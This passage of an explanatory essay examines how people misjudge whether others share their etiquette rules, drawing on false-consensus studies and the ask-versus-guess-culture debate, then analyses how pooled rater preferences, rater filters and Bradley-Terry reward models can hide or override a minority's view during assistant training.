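Krueger and Clement also told some of the students about the bias and asked them to allow for it when judging the 40 statements. Others saw the true percentage after each guess, and a third group got both the warning and the true figures. None of this significantly reduced the gap between the guesses of those who agreed with a statement and those who disagreed, although seeing the true figures cut the average error from about 22 points to about 19.

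Dawes was right, however, that people's own views carry some information about what others think. The students' estimates correlated only slightly with the true figures (0.07), and that correlation disappeared when the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. But students with unusual views projected as much as those with typical views, so projection misled them the most.

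Paying people for accuracy may not stop them from assuming that others are like them. In *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, Proto and Sgroi (2011) offered 154 students at the University of Warwick a £5 bonus if a randomly selected answer was within 10% of the truth. The students still thought that others resembled them in politics, happiness and choice of mobile phone. Tall students also gave higher estimates of their fellow students' height than short students did, even though anyone can observe height.

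The evidence for this bias conflicts. Proto and Sgroi acknowledge that Engelmann and Strobel (2001) did not find it when participants were told what others had chosen. Those participants used the information correctly and gave their own choices no extra weight. Proto and Sgroi suggest that their own students were more biased partly because they had formed their beliefs over many years, and partly because they had to rely on what they had noticed themselves. Beliefs about etiquette seem to form in much the same way, since nobody tells a new employee how many colleagues dislike phone calls. It is less clear whether giving people this information would correct their estimates, because Krueger and Clement's students largely kept theirs, while Engelmann and Strobel's participants did not.

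### Scoring agreement and awareness together

Most of these experiments covered no more than a few dozen questions. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) used 4,407 claims and 2,046 raters. The claims came from news articles, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, collections of facts for AI research, and suggestions by online participants. Each rater judged 50 randomly chosen claims, so each claim had about 23 judges, according to Nguyen and colleagues, who later put the same questions to language models. For every claim, raters gave their own view and said whether most other people would agree.

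From the answers, Whiting and Watts calculated how far each claim counts as common sense. If a share p of people agree with a claim, its consensus score is

c = 2 × |p − 0.5|.

This is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. The claim's awareness score, a, is the share of people who correctly say which side most others are on. The overall score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

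m = √(c × a).

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of the 22 thought most others would agree. The claim scores 0.73 for consensus, 0.95 for awareness, and 83% overall.

The same method can score the claim that unannounced calls are fine in each of the four imaginary offices. In the office with an invisible disagreement, everyone thinks most colleagues share their view, so only the 60% in camp 1 identify the majority correctly.

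| Office | Consensus | Awareness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open agreement | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Pluralistic ignorance | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Open disagreement (60 to 40) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 45% |
| Invisible disagreement (60 to 40) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 35% |

The overall score barely separates the two divided offices, so for etiquette, awareness is more informative on its own.

In the real data, plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest, according to CSSLab, the University of Pennsylvania research group where Whiting and Watts work. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that facts scored 9 points higher than opinions on average. People split almost evenly over some familiar sayings, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 endorsed. Rules of etiquette are opinions about social life, so they probably resemble the sayings more than the facts.

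Age, education and political leaning made no significant difference to people's own scores, Penn Today reports, but people who were better at understanding what others think tended to score higher. Age may therefore help predict which side of a disagreement someone is on, as it does for cursing in public, without being much help in predicting how well they know the other side's views.

Whiting and Watts also examined how many beliefs people share, and how many people share them. They linked people to claims in a network and used a statistical model to predict the ratings people had not given. They looked for groups whose members agreed on a set of claims and on what other people believe about those claims. Most groups contained either few people or few claims. Whiting concludes that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own".

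The results call for some caution, partly because the researchers did not define "most other people". A rater who was thinking of friends and neighbours could have described them accurately and still been wrong about the whole sample.

### How little of the evidence is about manners

Hardly any of these questions concern etiquette, meaning rules about how to treat other people. They cover things like wearing a sandwich board, liking poetry or owning a certain phone. None of these researchers asked people whether it is acceptable to phone unannounced or recline a seat, and then asked them to estimate what share of others would agree.

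Three of Krueger and Clement's statements come fairly close to etiquette, because they concern what people mind. In the national sample, 36% agreed with "I do not mind being made fun of". Students who agreed guessed that 42% of people would, while students who disagreed guessed 27%. Both groups overestimated how many people were like them, so this is a modest invisible disagreement about teasing. The statement about criticism and scolding gave a similar result. For "I am embarrassed by dirty stories", 29% of people agreed, but students who agreed guessed 48%. Students who disagreed underestimated how many people were like them.

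Opinion polls have measured people's confidence instead. In the 2024 survey that found wide splits over pets in shops and cursing, Pew Research Center also asked how easy people personally find it to know "what's appropriate to do in public", and 84% said very or somewhat easy. That share is so large that there must be many confident people on both sides of the pet question. At least 29% of adults found it easy to know what's appropriate and thought bringing a pet into a shop was rarely or never acceptable, while at least 38% found it easy and thought bringing a pet was acceptable at least sometimes. Some of them may have known that others disagree, since Pew asked only how easy they found it to know what was appropriate.

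Far fewer Americans are confident that they know what offends other people. In Pew Research Center's *Public Highly Critical of State of Political Discourse in the U.S.*, published in June 2019, 48% said it was hard to know what others might find offensive. Pew asked people to think about "the kind of language people use", according to the Benton Institute's *US public has little confidence in social media companies*, so the answers concern words rather than conduct. Six in ten of those who considered it very important to avoid offensive language said it was easy to know what offends others, compared with 41% of those who thought it not too important or not at all important.

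The same survey shows that people can be well aware of a disagreement. In it, 65% said Americans don't generally agree on what counts as sexist language, and 61% said the same of racist language. People argue about these subjects in public. Pew did not ask a comparable question about table manners or phone calls.

### When people share the rule but misjudge each other

*Wait or Eat?* (Paley, Scopelliti and Steinmetz, 2025) reports experiments on a rule of etiquette, waiting to eat until everyone at the table has food, and they reveal a different kind of mistake. In a pilot survey of 625 people from 91 countries, 91% said that people in their country of origin expect this. This is a perceived norm, and it suggests that people largely agree on what the rule is.

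The researchers then ran six experiments with a total of 1,907 participants. Participants imagined eating out with one other person when only one meal had arrived. For some it was their own, and for others it was their companion's. In the first experiment, they rated what the person with food should do, from 1 (definitely wait) to 7 (definitely start eating). The average was 2.3 when the food was their own and 4.7 when it was their companion's. People thought they should wait themselves, but were much less strict about whether their companion should.

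Good manners could explain that difference, since it is polite to tell a companion to start. The participants' predictions about feelings are harder to explain this way. On a scale from −10 (very bad) to 10 (very good), people expected to feel bad if they ate first (−5.6), but thought a companion who did so would feel almost neutral (−0.3). They expected to feel good about waiting (5.9), but thought a companion would feel only slightly good (1.1). Paley and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so the two groups should have been equally sensitive on average. Participants either underestimated how much the rule matters to others or exaggerated how much it matters to themselves.

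The researchers tried two ways to reduce the gap. In one experiment, they asked some participants to write down three things that their companion might be thinking or feeling. This reduced the difference between what participants thought they should do and what they thought a companion should do from 2.9 points to 2.1. In the other, the person without food told the one with food to go ahead. Participants became more willing to start eating, but they still held themselves to a stricter standard than their companion. Even with permission, those whose food had come first gave an average answer of 2.9, well towards the waiting end of the scale.

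All of this evidence comes from imagined restaurant scenarios, and the online participants in the main experiments all lived in the United States. If the finding holds more widely, knowing how many people hold each view won't be enough to prevent offence. A caller might know that 40% of colleagues object to unannounced calls and still think they object only mildly.

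## Why does the disagreement stay hidden?

Someone who has worked in offices for twenty years may still not realize that colleagues disagree about phone etiquette. Most people they know well grew up with the same rules, and colleagues who seem to agree with them may be picturing a different kind of call. The people they offend often say nothing, and when someone else breaks a rule they follow, it looks like bad manners rather than a different rule.

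### Growing up with the same rules

People learn many everyday norms at home, where there is little disagreement to notice. A commenter on *Ask and Guess*, a LessWrong essay, grew up in a family where anyone who wanted the last piece of chicken had to pick it up with the serving spoon, offer it to someone else, and wait for the obligatory refusal. Usually they had to offer it to the whole table before eating it. A college friend who came to dinner found this so baffling that the commenter told her to assume nobody could ever eat the last piece. In another commenter's household, a last piece meant the host hadn't cooked enough.

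A one-sided circle can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose someone who objects to unannounced calls knows the views of 20 family members and friends, 14 of whom also object. Counting their own view, that makes 15 objectors among 21 people. By the urn formula from the previous section, they should estimate that the share of all people who object is

(15 + 1) / (21 + 2) = 16/23, or about 70%.

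In the phone-call example, camp 2 guesses this, although the true figure is 40%. Meeting more people doesn't help if they come from the same circles. An objector with 100 acquaintances, 70 of them objectors, still estimates 70% and has more reason to feel sure of it.

The evidence that people's circles are this one-sided about etiquette is mostly anecdotal. In the podcast debate *Guess culture vs. ask culture* (Clearer Thinking, 2022), Sam Rosen says society sorts people by education and wealth, but not by how easily they say no to a request. Will Eden replies that close friends are probably alike in this too. If Rosen is right, people should fairly often meet others who differ from them on this, and something else must keep them from noticing the disagreement.

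### Picturing different acts

People can also answer the same question differently because they imagine different situations. Suppose two people are asked whether it is all right to phone a colleague without texting first. One imagines a two-minute question at eleven in the morning and says yes, while the other imagines a phone ringing during a presentation and says no. If each assumes that everyone else is imagining the same call they are, each will expect most people to agree with them.

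Psychologists call this filling-in of details construal. Gilovich tested its role in four studies (*Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, 1990). The false consensus effect tended to be larger for questions that left more room for interpretation, and it was larger when people answered a general version of a question than a specific one. People who made different choices had interpreted the options differently, in ways that matched their choices. When Gilovich led people to interpret the options the same way, they tended to choose the same one.

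Some quarrels over etiquette might therefore shrink if people described the act in more detail. But vague wording can also hide a real disagreement. Both camps in the phone-call example could agree that people shouldn't waste a colleague's time. One takes this to mean making a quick call instead of sending ten messages, and the other takes it to mean sending a text the colleague can answer later. They could talk at length about being considerate without finding out that they disagree.

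### Saying nothing to the offender

A complaint would tell people that they had broken someone else's rule, but people who are bothered often don't complain. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), 257 Dutch adults reported every day for two weeks on behaviour they considered immoral, unacceptable or improper. They confronted the offender in 35% of cases, avoided the offender in 35%, and told someone else in the offender's absence in 44%. Even when they were present and could have spoken up, they did so only 43% of the time.

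Participants were more likely to confront people they valued and less likely to confront people with more power. So complaints often go to people close to the complainer, who may well share the rule. A manager who phones without warning is less likely to hear a complaint. The employee may complain to a sympathetic friend instead, and the friend's agreement makes the rule look more universal than it is.

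These reports included wrongs much worse than a breach of etiquette. Participants confronted people less often over serious wrongs, so they might speak up more readily about small ones. But many people think it best to let small things pass. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people to rate how appropriate various responses to a breach were, on a scale from 0 to 5. Doing nothing averaged 2.67, an angry remark 2.61, gossip 2.40 and avoiding the person in future 2.02. Doing nothing scored highest in 31 countries and the angry remark in the other 26. Participants rated doing nothing as more appropriate when they considered the breach milder.

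People in richer countries tended to rate gossip as more appropriate and angry remarks as less appropriate. In countries where people approved more of gossip, they also reported gossiping more often (a correlation of 0.60).

However, the researchers didn't ask about the kind of friendly remark a tactful colleague might make. They also chose acts that few people defend. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* uses the same kind of scenarios, including singing in a library and sleeping in a restaurant. It is less clear how often people speak up about an act that many others consider polite.

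### Bad manners or a different rule?

An offended person who says nothing still has to explain the offence to themselves. Ross and colleagues found in their sandwich-board study that people tend to think a choice unlike their own reveals something about the chooser's character. Someone who answers the phone and thinks the caller is inconsiderate has no reason to wonder whether the caller follows a different rule.

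How reasonable this is depends on how common they think the other rule is. Suppose a share q of people object to unannounced calls, 10% of these objectors phone without warning anyway, and everyone with the opposite rule phones. The probability that a caller is knowingly breaking the objectors' rule is then

0.1q / (0.1q + 1 − q).

If only 40% of people object, as in the phone-call example, this probability is about 6%. An objector who thinks 95% of people object will put it at 66%. Someone who believes everyone objects will put it at 100%, and no number of calls can change their mind, because they will see each caller as another rude person.

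Camp 2's average guess was that 70% of people object, which gives a probability of only 19%, so these objectors should usually give the caller the benefit of the doubt. They may not do so in practice, because a ringing phone doesn't remind them that people disagree.

### Ask culture and guess culture

A popular account of opposed rules about requests comes from a 2007 exchange on MetaFilter, an online forum. A man posted a question after an acquaintance asked to stay with him and his wife for a few days. As Drum (2010) retells it in the magazine Mother Jones, the couple were agonising over how to refuse politely. Andrea Donderi, who posted as "tangerine", replied that two cultures had collided. In Ask Culture, people may ask for anything, as long as they accept that the answer may be no. In Guess Culture, people avoid making a request unless they are "pretty sure the answer will be yes".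 Instead, they drop hints and hope for an offer.

The same words mean different things under the two rules.

| What someone says | To an asker | To a guesser |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I stay with you?" | A question, to which "no" is a fine answer | Pressure from someone who expects a yes |
| "I'd better start looking for a hotel." | News about travel plans | An opening for the host to offer a room |

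An asker who wants to stay with a guesser might ask directly, expecting the host to refuse if it's inconvenient. The host would never ask without being fairly sure of a yes, so the question seems presumptuous. Refusing may also feel impossible. In *How can I learn to navigate Guess Culture?* (2019), another MetaFilter thread, someone who grew up as a guesser explains that "I'm not permitted to say no to you if you ask". So the host agrees, resents it, and complains to a friend who is also a guesser, while the visitor concludes from the yes that asking worked.

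Now suppose the guesser is travelling and hopes to stay with the asker. The guesser mentions needing a hotel, and the asker helpfully recommends one. The guesser takes this as a refusal and thinks the asker is cold. If the asker later learns what the guesser wanted, the hint looks evasive, even manipulative, because the guesser could have just asked. Each now explains the exchange by the other's character, and neither has learned that the other follows a different rule.

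The couple on MetaFilter did learn it, because they described their problem to strangers. Donderi's comment, as Wei reposted it in *Ask Culture vs Guess Culture*, includes an aside telling the man that he is obviously a guesser.

### Does the distinction hold up?

Ask and guess culture are informal labels, and Eden says in the podcast that nobody has formally defined them in a study. The New Republic's *Ask, Don't Guess* quotes the writer Oliver Burkeman, who calls the difference "a spectrum, not a dichotomy". *Obligated to Respond*, a 2025 essay, replaces the two cultures with a count of how many "echoes" a speaker considers. A blunt speaker considers none, while a more careful one considers how the listener will feel. A third also considers how the listener's likely reaction puts pressure on the speaker, and so on.

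Two guessers can also misunderstand each other. One commenter on *Ask and Guess*, who came from a Hispanic immigrant family, dated a woman from upper-class New England. Both families relied on hints, but the hints were different, and the commenter missed the cues despite knowing what was going on.

Some research comes close to testing the idea. Holtgraves developed a questionnaire on how indirectly people speak and how much they look for hidden meanings in what others say. Koreans scored higher than Americans on both. But *Choosing One's Words* (Berrios, Hu and Vaid, 2025) found no overall difference between 56 native English speakers and 32 native Korean speakers. Both samples were small, and the Koreans were studying in the United States, where they may have adapted to local habits.

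People in very different places handle tiny favours in much the same way. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* uses video of relatives and acquaintances in eight cultures on five continents to study requests such as passing a utensil. People made these requests very often and usually got what they asked for, and those who declined normally gave a reason. If ask and guess cultures differ, it is probably over bigger favours, such as the use of a spare room. None of these studies sorted people into askers and guessers or measured how common they think the other rule is, so the explanation of why the split stays hidden is plausible but untested.

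### Is it better to guess, ask or explain?

The New Republic's writer thinks guessers are simply wrong, because asking is how people find out what others want. Rosen argues more carefully that a rule against asking unless a yes is likely prevents every request with a one-in-five chance of success, including some that the other person would gladly have granted. The rule is hardest on people with unusual tastes and on autistic people who find hints difficult to read.

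Eden defends guessing by saying that nearly everyone wants others to understand them without being told. Hoffman builds on this in *Guess culture screens for trying to cooperate*, arguing that the effort of working out what someone wants is a sign of goodwill, because a friendly person would make it anyway and an exploiter would rather avoid it. Spelling out every rule would show exploiters the least they could do without breaking one. Hoffman admits that hints also shut out harmless strangers, and tells of a friend whose family sat down in dune grass. When a park ranger remarked that "we try to protect that", the friend promised to be careful and went back to reading. The ranger finally told them to leave.

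Asking has hidden drawbacks too. Drum doubts that all askers accept refusals easily. A commenter on *Ask and Guess* imagines a boss who invites everyone to work unpaid overtime and lets them refuse. The few who agree look devoted, so others start agreeing in order to look devoted too, and soon refusing looks disloyal. The boss notices the resentment and starts asking only when necessary. The office has become a guess culture, because employees are hardly free to refuse when people draw conclusions from a refusal.

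Neither hinting nor asking reliably exposes the disagreement. A guesser's hint works only on people who already know the rule, and an asker who hears "no" learns that the room is unavailable but not that the question gave offence.

Some people therefore state their own rule, beginning with "in my culture", even if that culture is a single family or one person. Someone might tell a colleague, "In my culture, a call without a text means that something is wrong." This explains why the call was alarming without claiming that everyone sees it that way or that the caller should have known. The caller can then describe their own rule, and the two can decide what to do. The New Republic similarly suggests that people say whether they are askers or guessers.

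The practice is limited because someone who thinks a rule is universal has no reason to add the phrase. A guesser may also hear the explanation as a polite demand. The phrase is probably most useful just after a surprise, when an offended person can still wonder whether the other person was following a different rule.

### How a split comes to light

Moving to another country brings people into contact with others who grew up differently. Science Norway's report on the 57-country survey describes the "countless unwritten rules" that make life hard for newcomers to Norway, where people have little tolerance for standing out. Shorter moves can have the same effect. The commenter with the chicken ritual went from a family of guessers to a technical university full of askers, and took some years to accept that the two styles were incompatible.

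Sharing a home makes a disagreement harder to avoid, because the offence recurs every day. Forman and Wellington (2026), in *My roommate's girlfriend is basically living with us*, answer a newspaper reader whose flatmate's girlfriend stays most nights, keeps things in the fridge and uses the washer. The reader wants to know when it would be all right to ask her for rent. Forman admits to once being the flatmate with the live-in partner, so the reader at least hears from the other side. But the reader was still asking a newspaper what to say, which suggests that even daily irritation doesn't guarantee a conversation at home.

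Polls reach people who would never complain to anyone's face, and a precise question makes respondents less likely to picture different acts. An AI assistant could share the results, though whether it should is a separate question. Publishing the figures may not be enough, since the students in Krueger and Clement's study kept assuming that others were like them even after seeing the true percentages.

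Online arguments bring together strangers who would otherwise never meet, and can reveal people's reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself. But they don't reliably show how many people hold each view, because those who bother to argue may feel much more strongly than everyone else.

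## What does training on pooled preferences do to a hidden split?

Companies that train assistants sometimes ask several people to judge the same pair of replies, so their records could reveal disagreements that the raters never notice. But developers often merge these judgements into a single label before anyone can study them. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters compared the replies in each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

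Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divisive if raters preferred different replies and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive. The researchers then read samples of the divisive pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

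| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Errors in a reply | 14 | 24 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5 | 4 |
| What the model is able to do | 4 | 4 |

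Errors contributed to at most a quarter of the cases, while more than three-quarters involved things like length, complexity or how to interpret an unclear request. The list has no category for opposite advice about manners, so it can't be used to measure how often raters disagree about that.

Screening raters for expertise doesn't remove the disagreement. Two of MultiPref's four raters were crowdworkers and two were experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' judgements ranked the dataset's six AI models in the same order, so a company that checks only which model wins overall could miss the disagreement. Jha calculates an 86% probability that switching groups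 would change a ranking of ten models.

### How reward models score divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on both datasets to see whether the scores reflected the splits. They used the gap between two replies' scores to calculate the probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring reply. For models trained on MultiPref's majority labels, this probability averaged 0.79 when raters agreed and 0.80 when they were divided. Training on every individual judgement lowered the averages to 0.67 and 0.66, still nearly the same for both kinds of pair. Using a small score gap to identify divisive pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

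Developers also use language models as judges, with similar results. One judge picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed (74% of MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73%). In another test, replies that asked the user to clarify an unclear request scored an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for replies that covered several interpretations. If judges also give lower scores to clarifying questions about etiquette, they will discourage an assistant from asking which rule a colleague follows. The reward models and judges in these tests date from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

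### When is disagreement more than noise?

Standard reward modelling treats disagreement as random error around a score that everyone shares. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give three conditions under which this is reasonable. Raters must understand the question the same way, they must have settled views, and the task must capture those views without distorting them. A comparison between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one may well meet all three.

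To see how settled people's views are, the researchers looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points differently on separate occasions. One person rated the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the cases and seemed to have formed one on the spot in another 14. Four looked like mistakes, and only one seemed to be a genuine view that was still taking shape. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how many ratings in general don't reflect a real preference.

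Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale, more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

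People with a firm rule about phone calls would probably give the same answer next month. The condition most likely to fail for etiquette is a shared understanding of the question, because the two camps mean different things by a "considerate" reply. The researchers point out that consistency checks can't detect this, since each rater applies their own interpretation consistently. The checks might even favour camp 2, because camp 1's preference is slight, so its members may change their answers more often and be more likely to fail the checks.

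Disagreement also depends on which answers raters are allowed to give. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysian participants judged replies to 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies. Three participants marked each reply as acceptable or not and explained why, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more replies were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants.

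That percentage is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The written explanations are better evidence that people saw distinct merits in different replies. In one case, all three participants accepted practical advice about a village proverb, and two also accepted a reply that read the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult.

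If participants had been forced to choose, one of those replies would have lost, and the data wouldn't have shown that most participants found it acceptable. In the phone-call example, camp 1's raters may be quite happy with advice to ask the colleague, but if they like phoning slightly more, the data would show only that this advice lost.

### Why etiquette is a hard case

Developers may miss a hidden split if they look only at questions that raters find doubtful, because a rater who thinks a rule is universal has no reason to report doubt. Raters' confidence can be a poor guide to disagreement on other subjects too. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three people rated how subjective various texts were and how certain they felt. The researchers expected less certainty about texts that divided the raters, but found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.09).

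Raters may not notice their disagreement even when it has been measured. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes students who labelled data in groups. Most said their group had reached consensus, although a standard statistic showed only moderate agreement. Some had calculated the statistic themselves and still reported consensus.

Small panels can hide a split completely. Three raters drawn at random from the population in the phone-call example all belong to the same camp 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), which makes the question look settled. Camp 2 has a majority on 35% of panels, so the label may favour either rule depending on which raters are chosen. When a panel splits two to one, it is hard to tell why. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that the dissenting rater may have a different standard or may have misread the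 post.

Quality filters create another problem because many treat unusual answers as a sign of careless work. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of finding spammers, people who click through a task without doing it properly. They found only two suitable datasets with known spammers, one with 123 people's safety judgements and the other with 207 crowdworkers' opinions about their work. The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. Once they removed more than about 5%, the average answer moved away from the genuine raters' average.

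The filters often removed honest people who disagreed. Most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. A spammer who always picks the most common answer agrees with others more often than an honest member of a minority does. *NUTMEG* (2025) similarly warns that traditional statistical models of rater quality can make good raters who systematically disagree look like bad ones.

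Among 100 raters from the phone-call example, each member of camp 1 agrees with 59 of the other 99, and each member of camp 2 agrees with 39. If such a filter removes the ten raters who agree least with the rest, all ten will come from camp 2, whose share falls from 40% to 33%. Real raters judge many questions, and someone in the minority about phone calls may be in the majority about other things. The filter is therefore most likely to remove people whose manners differ in many ways from those of the other raters, such as a few older people in a mostly young group.

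Developers can also discard a question that raters disagree on, instead of discarding a rater. According to Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2's original public release left out the pairs with the most disagreement. This avoids training on doubtful labels, but it also removes the evidence that people disagree.

Some training data about etiquette records only one person's judgement. For *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", inspired by 104,000 everyday situations, many of them from advice columns and online forums. The instructions told workers to explain the basics of social norms as they would to a five-year-old, which encourages simple, general rules. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule, but researchers collected several people's judgements for only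 some of the rules. A worker from camp 2 could write that it is rude to phone without texting first, and another could estimate that nearly everyone agrees, so a perceived norm would enter the data as if it had been measured.

### What a reward model learns from two camps

Suppose none of these filters removes anyone, and the company has plenty of choices from both camps. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two replies' scores determines how often raters should prefer one to the other. If 60% of raters choose the advice to phone, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether the raters were two camps that always choose by their own rule or nearly indifferent people who each choose that advice 60% of the time, so the company can't tell from the scores which population it has.

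In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze the case of more than two options. They write the utility a person assigns to an option, or how much they value it, as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context, such as the rater's camp. The reward model is given a but not z, so it can learn only from p(a, b), the overall share of comparisons in which raters choose option a over option b.

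A reward model trained on pooled preferences provably ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, in which raters compare every pair equally often, and a model that can give each option any score.

This follows from how the scores are fitted. Leaving aside a small technical correction that keeps the scores from becoming too large, training adjusts them until each option's predicted wins match its actual wins. For every option a with score r(a), the Bradley-Terry predictions on the left must equal the actual win rates on the right:

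Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over all the other options b. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so an option that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

The researchers also trained reward models on real comparisons between chatbot replies. Raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the pooled data didn't record which. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness. Pooling the data had produced a standard between the two that raters had never been instructed to use.

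### How the least valued reply can win

In the phone-call example, suppose raters compare three replies. Reply A says to call, reply B says to text first, and reply C says to ask how the colleague likes to be reached. The utilities in this table and the sizes of the camps are invented.

| | Call (A) | Text first (B) | Ask (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for camp 1 (60%) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Utility for camp 2 (40%) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
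| Average utility | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.08 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The average utility of asking, for instance, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.08. For the win rates, suppose that raters always choose the reply they value more. Camp 1 prefers A to both alternatives, so A wins 60% of its comparisons with each. C wins 60% of its comparisons with B, from camp 1's votes, and 40% of its comparisons with A, from camp 2's, for an average of 50%. B wins only when the rater is from camp 2, so it wins 40% of its comparisons.

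The reward model therefore ranks A first, although A's average utility is less than a third of C's. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

These gaps are small, but the next stage of training can magnify them. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard formula, each reply's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(score / w), where w is the weight of the penalty. If the three replies start out equally likely and w is 0.1, the assistant will recommend phoning about 93% of the time, even though only 60% of people prefer that rule, and only slightly.

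This happens because a choice shows which reply a rater prefers but not by how much. Camp 1's utility of 1 for phoning counts the same as camp 2's utility of 5 for texting first, because each is its camp's favourite. If camp 2's utilities were a hundred times smaller, its raters would make the same choices, but phoning would have the highest average utility. So the same data can come from a population where phoning is the best of the three replies or from one where it is the worst. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from any number of such comparisons alone.

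They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little time but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

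Asking the colleague (C) would be a good compromise, but the larger camp's favourite always scores higher. If camp 1's share is p, A wins a share p of its comparisons on average and B wins 1 − p. C always wins half, because camp 1 prefers it to B and camp 2 prefers it to A. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a compromise has the highest total utility but loses the Borda count by 3 points to 4.

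Raters who knew about the split could change the result. Suppose camp 2's raters realised they were in the minority and pretended to prefer C to B. C would then win every comparison with B and 40% of those with A, for an average of 70%, and would beat A. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count can give raters this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. But in the phone-call example, camp 2's raters think 70% of people agree with them, so they expect texting first to win and see no reason to compromise.

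### What if raters are inconsistent?

The result depends on raters always choosing the reply they value more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analyse a more realistic case in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, where each person chooses with some randomness, following their own Bradley-Terry model. People then choose less consistently between replies they value about equally, so their consistency gives some information about how strongly they prefer one reply to another.

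In the phone-call example, members of camp 1 would choose A over C only 55% of the time, because their utilities for the two are close. Members of camp 2 would choose C over A 98% of the time. The table shows how the average win rates change with the amount of randomness.

| How raters choose | Call (A) | Text first (B) | Ask (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Bradley-Terry randomness | 39% | 52% | 59% |
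| The same, with all utilities multiplied by ten | 56% | 40% | 54% |
| With no randomness | 60% | 40% | 50% |

With the original utilities, the randomness in raters' choices leads to the correct ranking of the three replies. Multiplying the utilities by ten makes raters choose less randomly, and phoning ranks first again.

Gölz and colleagues measure the harm as "distortion", the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training achieves. In the version of the example without randomness, an assistant that always recommended phoning would have a distortion of 2.08 / 0.6, or about 3.5. For RLHF, the worst possible distortion grows at least in proportion to how decisively people choose. If each person provides only one comparison, no method can rule out distortion.

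Etiquette may be closer to the decisive end, since people who consider a rule obvious probably apply it without hesitation. Inconsistency also indicates how strongly people feel only if they are more inconsistent about things that matter less to them. The findings of Ghafouri and colleagues cast doubt on this, because they include inconsistency even about a serious harm. One person in their data rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 for harm, but gave 0 to a reworded request with the same meaning.

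### Is it fair to let the majority win?

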